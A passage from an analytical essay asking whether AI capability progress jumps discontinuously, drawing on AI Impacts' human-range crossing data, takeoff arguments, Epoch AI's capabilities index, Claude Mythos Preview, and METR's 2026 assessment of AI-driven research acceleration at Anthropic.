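AI Impacts replied that people differ so much that there is no single human level to pass, and that machines overtake people at different times on different tasks. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some widely important mental ability. Yudkowsky had argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein stand almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, so an AI would pass from one to the other very quickly.

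Games are the easiest place to check this because machines have already crossed the human range in several of them. The table gives AI Impacts' dates for these crossings.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, rated about 800 | Highest-rated player, 2,851 | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Top-ranked player | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
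| StarCraft | Somebody who recently learned the game | Strong professional | 1998–2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | Untrained person, 81% correct | Trained person, 94.9% correct | 2012–2015 | 3 |

Other games fit the slower pattern. AI took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at English draughts, according to AI Impacts (2020). *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports an 18-year gap in a form of poker, from "better than average" in 1997 to an unbeatable program in 2015.

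Both the start and end dates are debatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 2006 as the end date because a program's rating first passed the best human's that year. Many people would choose 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. The start date, 1957, comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find.

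In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) had only informed guesses about early programs, which seldom played in tournaments. She could say that they beat beginners by 1987, but not when they first did so. The date when AI passed the best human players is more certain. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

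The StarCraft figure combines two different games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates beginner-level AI to the original 1998 game, according to people who write programs for it, but AlphaStar played StarCraft II. AlphaStar also hadn't surpassed every human player. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that in 2019 it ranked in the top 0.15 per cent of 90,000 European players, so up to about 135 people could have been at its level or above.

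ImageNet is an exception, partly because it has no professionals to compare AI against. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the beginner level at the median of five people who tried the task. It sets the expert level at the 5.1 per cent error rate of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Professionals might have done much better, and AI would then have needed longer to catch them. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1 per cent error rate as average human performance. It puts AI at beginner level in 2013 and superhuman level in 2017, so the crossing takes four years instead of AI Impacts' three.

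The games are good evidence that the range of human ability isn't tiny, but they don't show how hard it is to improve a mind. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that harmful mutations would make people vary in ability however hard minds are to improve. Breaking a random part can make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Yudkowsky later agreed that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, though he noted that AI was covering it in a small fraction of the field's 75-year history.

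### Are the crossings getting shorter?

In the table above, tasks with later starting dates have much shorter crossings, partly because the table includes only finished crossings. A crossing that began in 1998 and was over by 2020 can't have taken more than 22 years, whereas chess programs had time to take 49. Robots still succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to a 2026 survey that Margondai and colleagues cite, so handling everyday objects will eventually add a long crossing to the table.

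Language models seem to improve quickly at the expert end. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, specialists with doctorates scored 65 per cent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39. About a year later a model scored 87.7. Margondai and colleagues found that, where AI passed experts, it usually went from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. They discounted many of the results because companies had tested their own models or because models may have already seen the questions.

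However, these figures aren't comparable with the 49 years in chess, which cover the whole distance from beginner to champion. The next table compares crossings of the expert end only. The Go figure comes from Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), which puts the time Go programs took to go from losing to children to beating everyone at twenty years.

| Task | From | To | Time |
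|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy! quiz show | Weaker champions | Better than the best champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 years |
| Go | No win against a professional | Beat an 18-time world champion, 2016 | 6 months |
| GPQA science questions | Well below specialists | Well above specialists, 2024 | about 1 year |
| Maths Olympiad | Silver medal, with human help | Perfect score, 2026 | 2 years |

On this comparison, AI systems have passed quickly through the expert end of the human range for over a decade, with no clear trend in speed. The Olympiad covers an especially narrow part of that range, since even its weakest contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries. In 2026, only 7 of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

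AI's progress through the human range is harder to date in programming. *CodeElo* (2025) reports that in November 2024 a typical user of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, had a rating of just under 1,090, while someone better than 90 per cent of users had about 1,600. Since Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, the stronger programmer would finish ahead about 95 per cent of the time. In February 2025 OpenAI's o3 model would have ranked among the top 200 active users, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), though the very best people were still much stronger. This single ranking can't show how long models took to get from the middle of the range to near the top.

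The best evidence that human ability spans a narrow range comes from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

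| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The best single human result was an estimated 9.9 points, about 5 points above an ordinary person's and 4 below the AI's. In a separate test, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. Earlier AI systems had been no more persuasive than average people, so between those early studies and 2026, AI went from the middle of the human range to well past the top.

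Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters. As the argument from uneven skills predicts, an AI whose arguments were about as good as an expert's at equal length was already far more persuasive in practice.

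Persuasion is an important mental ability, and the human range looks narrow on this measure. AI Impacts said this kind of evidence would make it reconsider. But the studies covered short text conversations, mostly about a single policy. A great persuader may not do much better than a good one in ten minutes or so of chat, and the gap could be wider in a long negotiation or a friendship.

Even if AI passes through the human range quickly, its value may not arrive all at once. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. They rated the best 2025 model as good as or better than the human expert on just under half the tasks, roughly three times the share of the previous year's models. AI was overtaking people task by task, as AI Impacts expected, but businesses that need years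 to reorganise could experience such rapid progress much as they would a jump.

### AI that does AI research

People are the main source of intelligence, and they can't easily improve their own brains. AI could help design its successors, which could in turn help design theirs. This loop could start as soon as AI is good at AI research.

Two forces act on such a loop. Better AI does more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers make the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. The balance between them decides what happens. In an invented example, the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling takes k times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, then take

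12 × (1 − k¹⁰) ÷ (1 − k) months

unless k is exactly 1, in which case they take 120.

| Time for each doubling | k | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 1.1 | 191 |
| Same as the last | 1 | 120 |
| 20% shorter than the last | 0.8 | 54 |

In the last row, the tenth doubling takes less than two months. All the doublings after it would together take only about six more months if nothing else slowed progress. But researchers also need chips, electricity and time to run experiments, which would slow it.

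Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so people will see the loop building up. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but was not reassured by it. He argued that people took only about 10,000 years, almost no time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI, and that mediocre self-improvement in AI might likewise come only a month before the great kind. The table partly supports both views, since a loop with a k of 0.8 gives years of warning, while one that strengthened much faster would give very little.

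AI Impacts doubted the feedback-loop argument because so few feedback loops run away. It said it would change its mind if somebody found a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or if models built on measured relationships predicted very fast growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* predicts such growth, but it meets the second condition only in part because many of its inputs, such as how fast companies could expand chip production, were its author's own rough guesses. Its best guess was that as advanced AI arrived, the doubling time of the world economy would shrink by a factor of 3 or 4 a couple of times, with more than a 20 per cent chance of a single reduction by a factor greater than 8. Among the doublings it lists since 5000 BC, the biggest reduction from one to the next was by a factor of 2.7, in the nineteenth century.

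The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research has at least started gradually. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by 2025 the best systems could match human experts on some AI research problems that took up to about four hours, but they still struggled with longer ones. AI was therefore helping with research well before it could replace a researcher, which fits Christiano's picture better than it fits a sudden start.

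The last stage of automating AI research is harder to predict. If AI could do 95 per cent of the work, progress would be limited by how fast people could do the rest. Automating that last 5 per cent could quickly remove the limit. This is the most plausible of these arguments for a jump, because AI would only need to gain the last missing skill, without a new insight or a break in any skill's trend.

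## Has AI progress itself jumped so far?

The record of AI progress covers more than thirty years for chess and only a few for language models. No metric in it has clearly jumped ten years ahead of its trend. But progress sped up in 2024, and at one leading company its pace seems to have roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. People disagree about whether these changes were one-off steps or a lasting increase in speed.

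### Chess programs and AlexNet

AI Impacts tested two AI trends for its survey. One was the rating of the best chess program on a list kept by a Swedish computer-chess association. The largest departure from that trend between 1984 and 2018 came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress at the previous rate.

The other was the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The best program got 28.2 per cent of pictures wrong in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet cut the rate to 16.4 per cent. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of a linear trend. It was about four years ahead of an exponential one.

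The straight-line trend reaches zero errors in under eleven years, so even a perfect program would have been only 9.75 years ahead, and AlexNet could not have made a ten-year jump. Two earlier contests are also weak evidence of a trend. The result rules out an enormous leap in accuracy, but it does not measure AlexNet's importance well, since most leading teams switched to neural networks within two years.

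Go is the likeliest exception, if Christiano's guess of a ten-year lead for DeepMind's programs is right.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, described another kind of jump, in which larger language models have an ability that smaller ones lack. They called such abilities "emergent." For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose steeply once the model reached about 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

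A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer, and larger versions get each digit right more often. If getting one digit right is independent of getting the others right, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power.

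| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits needed changing, its improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for nearly right answers. Schaeffer's team also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable metric.

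This explains the shape of the curve, but the jump still matters, because a customer who needs a correct sum has little use for nine correct digits out of ten. Anyone tracking the number of correct digits would have seen the improvement coming, though, so this kind of jump is much less surprising than the one in explosives.

Emergence also describes how abilities change with a model's size, so an ability that emerges abruptly as models grow can still develop gradually over time. If companies quadruple their computing every year, an ability that needs ten times more computing to go from hopeless to reliable will take about twenty months to do so.

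### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

Single benchmarks are a poor source of long trends, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method treats each model as having an ability and each question as having a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is

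1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model's ability can then be estimated from whichever benchmarks it has taken. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study used four metrics: the ECI; an index of maths benchmarks; an index from the programming benchmark WeirdML; and the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means growth by a constant percentage. It fitted eight curves to each metric, where t is time.

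| Curve | Formula | Path of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | A different a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A step, a new pace, or both |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily rising pace |
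| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rising pace |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Pace rising by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process through the rest of the data. It chose its main measure, the typical error over the following six months, before seeing the results. It also checked whether removing any one model would change which curve performed best.

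Progress had sped up on three of the four metrics, and two separate lines forecast those three best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves forecast individual metrics nearly as well, so Epoch AI did not commit to a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for these conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers. These subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success. Progress may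 not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

In Epoch AI's public data, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. By the AI Impacts formula, this initial jump put it about two years ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's own trend for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year, which reduces the lead to ten or eleven months. But that figure includes models released after o1-mini, so it relies on data that didn't exist in September 2024. Since o1-mini, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

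It is clearer that progress sped up than when it did. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* puts the break in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with growth 90 per cent faster afterwards. It puts the break in time horizons in October, with growth 40 per cent faster. Reasoning was also not the only thing that changed around then, as companies were using more computing power for each answer and for reinforcement learning.

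The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. A company can easily increase its computing for reinforcement learning tenfold when the amount is small, but not when it already takes up half the company's computers. On this view, the faster growth since 2024 was partly a one-time gain spread over two or three years.

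### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the most discussed candidate for a jump since reasoning models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

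Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lay close to a line rising 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

Anthropic also checked whether the pace had changed by splitting the trend at an earlier model, fitting a line to each side, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With the split at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the split to Opus 4.6, from a little over two months later, raised the ratio to 4.28.

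The two figures differ so much because a single high score at the end of a series can look like very fast growth when spread over a short period. The next table shows the same 5.8-point lead as extra growth since various starting dates.

| Period over which the lead built up | Extra growth (points a year) | Total growth (points a year) | Multiple of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (since Opus 4.6) | 35 | 48 | 3.6 |
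| 4½ months (since Opus 4.5) | 16 | 29 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 6 | 19 | 1.4 |

This simple calculation doesn't reproduce Anthropic's fits exactly, but its results move in the same direction. A single model isn't enough to tell a one-time jump from the start of a steeper trend, so neither 1.86 nor 4.28 had much value as a forecast.

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the normal scatter. This is weak evidence about whether progress at the frontier sped up or Mythos Preview was a one-off, because Opus 4.7 was a separate, lower-scoring model, and Anthropic's researchers had almost no time to use Mythos Preview to improve it. Anthropic credited the gain in Mythos Preview to human research, without giving details.

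The lead was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software vulnerability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, was about three months ahead. Some people thought the two models were equal, partly because early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models were close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks.

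Finding weaknesses is a different skill from exploiting them, and a sharp rise in the number found may not reflect a jump in that skill. Across 21 large organisations, the count of serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that would search their code, so much more searching was going on. In curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting weaknesses, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them.

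### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off comes from several newer models that Anthropic had by the autumn but had not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on these models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people.

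From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR had reason to expect little change, because diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power meant that a marked speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else.

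Making 1.9 years of progress in one year puts a company about eleven months ahead of its old trend. The interval gives a lead of six to 22 months. None of these leads is close to ten years, and any single step was smaller still, because the lead built up over the whole year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the present speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the share at about 80 per cent, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace, and without it the company would have been moving at about 1.2 times that pace. METR also thought that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

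Staff estimates of their own productivity were much higher. Users of the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure would be hard to convert into overall progress, because experiments still need computing power. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that staff would need to be about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to make progress 1.75 times as fast.

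Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Members of its team disagreed with each other, as did Anthropic's researchers. One of those researchers favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them because explaining the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

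METR also listed reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks because AECI mostly covers tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates had risen again very recently and AECI has sometimes understated how quickly real-world effects grew.

### A step, a steeper line, or both?

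Judging by Anthropic's released models alone, Mythos Preview could have been a one-off step, with no change in the underlying pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he always doubted this view but thought it defensible until METR added the unreleased models, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.)

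The unreleased models help distinguish a one-off step from a sustained faster pace because the expected scores differ more as time passes. Six months would add about 7 points to AECI if progress returned to the old pace after a one-off step, but more than 14 if it continued at the recent pace of about 29 points a year. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, long enough after April for this difference to matter.

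There may have been both a jump and a steeper trend afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview did not fit by itself, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fitted quite well. If so, some of the steepness of METR's single line comes from the jump. dprkay also noted that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected, which is hard to dismiss with so few models and such wide error bars.

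Another objection is that progress did accelerate, but perhaps not because of AI help. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the leading companies separately. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist argued that if AI help had caused a second, industry-wide acceleration, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before the first speed-up. Instead, each company had one twofold speed-up, so Anthropic's may have come from adopting large-scale reasoning training later.

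Public scores give this some support. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026, a speed-up of 1.7 times. The best score from any company, however, followed a fairly straight line from September 2024 on. By mid-2026 Anthropic had slightly overtaken OpenAI, but the field as a whole had not clearly sped up a second time.

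METR's statement that other causes mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with this account, and the two explanations could both be partly right. They lead to different forecasts, because catching up on a training method is a one-time gain that should fade, while help from AI should increase as the models improve. Most of the evidence that might distinguish between them is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

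A total's growth can also accelerate while each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Over that time OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts at 100 and grows a steady 3.5 times a year, and another starts at 10 and grows a steady tenfold, their total grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third. Of the measures here, revenue also comes closest to capturing overall value, and it has grown very fast without a visible jump.

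### What the charts leave out

The time horizon has become the best-known measure of AI progress, and Lee (2026) summarises its rise in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
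| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, and looked to many people like a sudden acceleration. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving too few to establish its upper limit. Measured against growth since GPT-4, 12 hours puts Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of the trend. Five hours would put it three months behind, and 66 hours almost sixteen months ahead. A range that wide could easily hide a slowdown or a jump as large as the one in Mythos Preview.

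In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to METR's time horizon measure. He praised the care METR took with its 107 programming problems, but thought it was a mistake to rate a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to solve it. One problem, which involves matching payments across time zones and currencies, takes an expert almost 24 hours. He also mocked predictions, made by extending METR's chart, that AI would soon handle most messy tasks that take over an hour. The measured time horizon has since kept rising steeply, so his objection is now more useful as a warning about what the number means than as a reason to doubt that models are improving.

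Newer workplace evidence is similar. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam found that real projects were messier and that AI completed much shorter tasks on them. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, and four months is a short time to judge a trend. Still, his finding fits with METR's decision to limit its estimate to well-specified tasks.

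The way people build an index can also smooth out jumps. Researchers write harder benchmarks when models master the old ones, and companies train models to do well on the new ones. dprkay suspected that this biases ECI scores towards straight lines. If so, some of the steadiness comes from how progress is measured, and a real break could be larger than it appears.

### Ten years of progress on a fast trend

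The table lists the measured leads, for comparison with the survey's ten-year threshold.

| Advance | Metric | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet error rate | 3 to 4 years |
| o1-mini, 2024 | ECI | 10 months to 2 years |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Time horizon | 3 months (from 3 behind to 16 ahead) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | AECI | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 7 months (3 to 13) |
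| Anthropic's models, year to October 2026 | AECI | 11 months (6 to 22) |

All of them fall well short, as expected with such a fast trend. At 14 ECI points a year, ten years of progress is 140 points. StableLM, a small and weak language model from April 2023, scored 54, and Claude Fable 5, the best model in Epoch AI's data in June 2026, scored 162, a difference of 108 points. If a company had gone overnight from GPT-4, at 126, to Claude Fable 5, it would have been only 2.6 years ahead of the current trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted the jump as a discontinuity.

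The ten-year threshold is absurdly high when applied to the time horizon. If the horizon grows tenfold each year, ten years of progress would make it ten billion times longer. A model would have to jump from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 60 million years of full-time work. Even at the slower pace from before 2024, it would have to jump to tasks that take about 350 years.

A lasting acceleration would not count as a discontinuity either. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company gains 0.9 years on its old trend each year, so it would need about eleven years to get ten years ahead. Long before that, AI Impacts would have started a new trend at the faster pace.

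A more useful measure for AI is how far an advance gets ahead of the people who have to respond to it. Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity, yet Anthropic judged it dangerous enough to offer first to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Epoch AI thought wide access to such models would force companies to fix weaknesses much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. If the model had arrived on trend, in about November 2026, companies would have had about seven more months to prepare.
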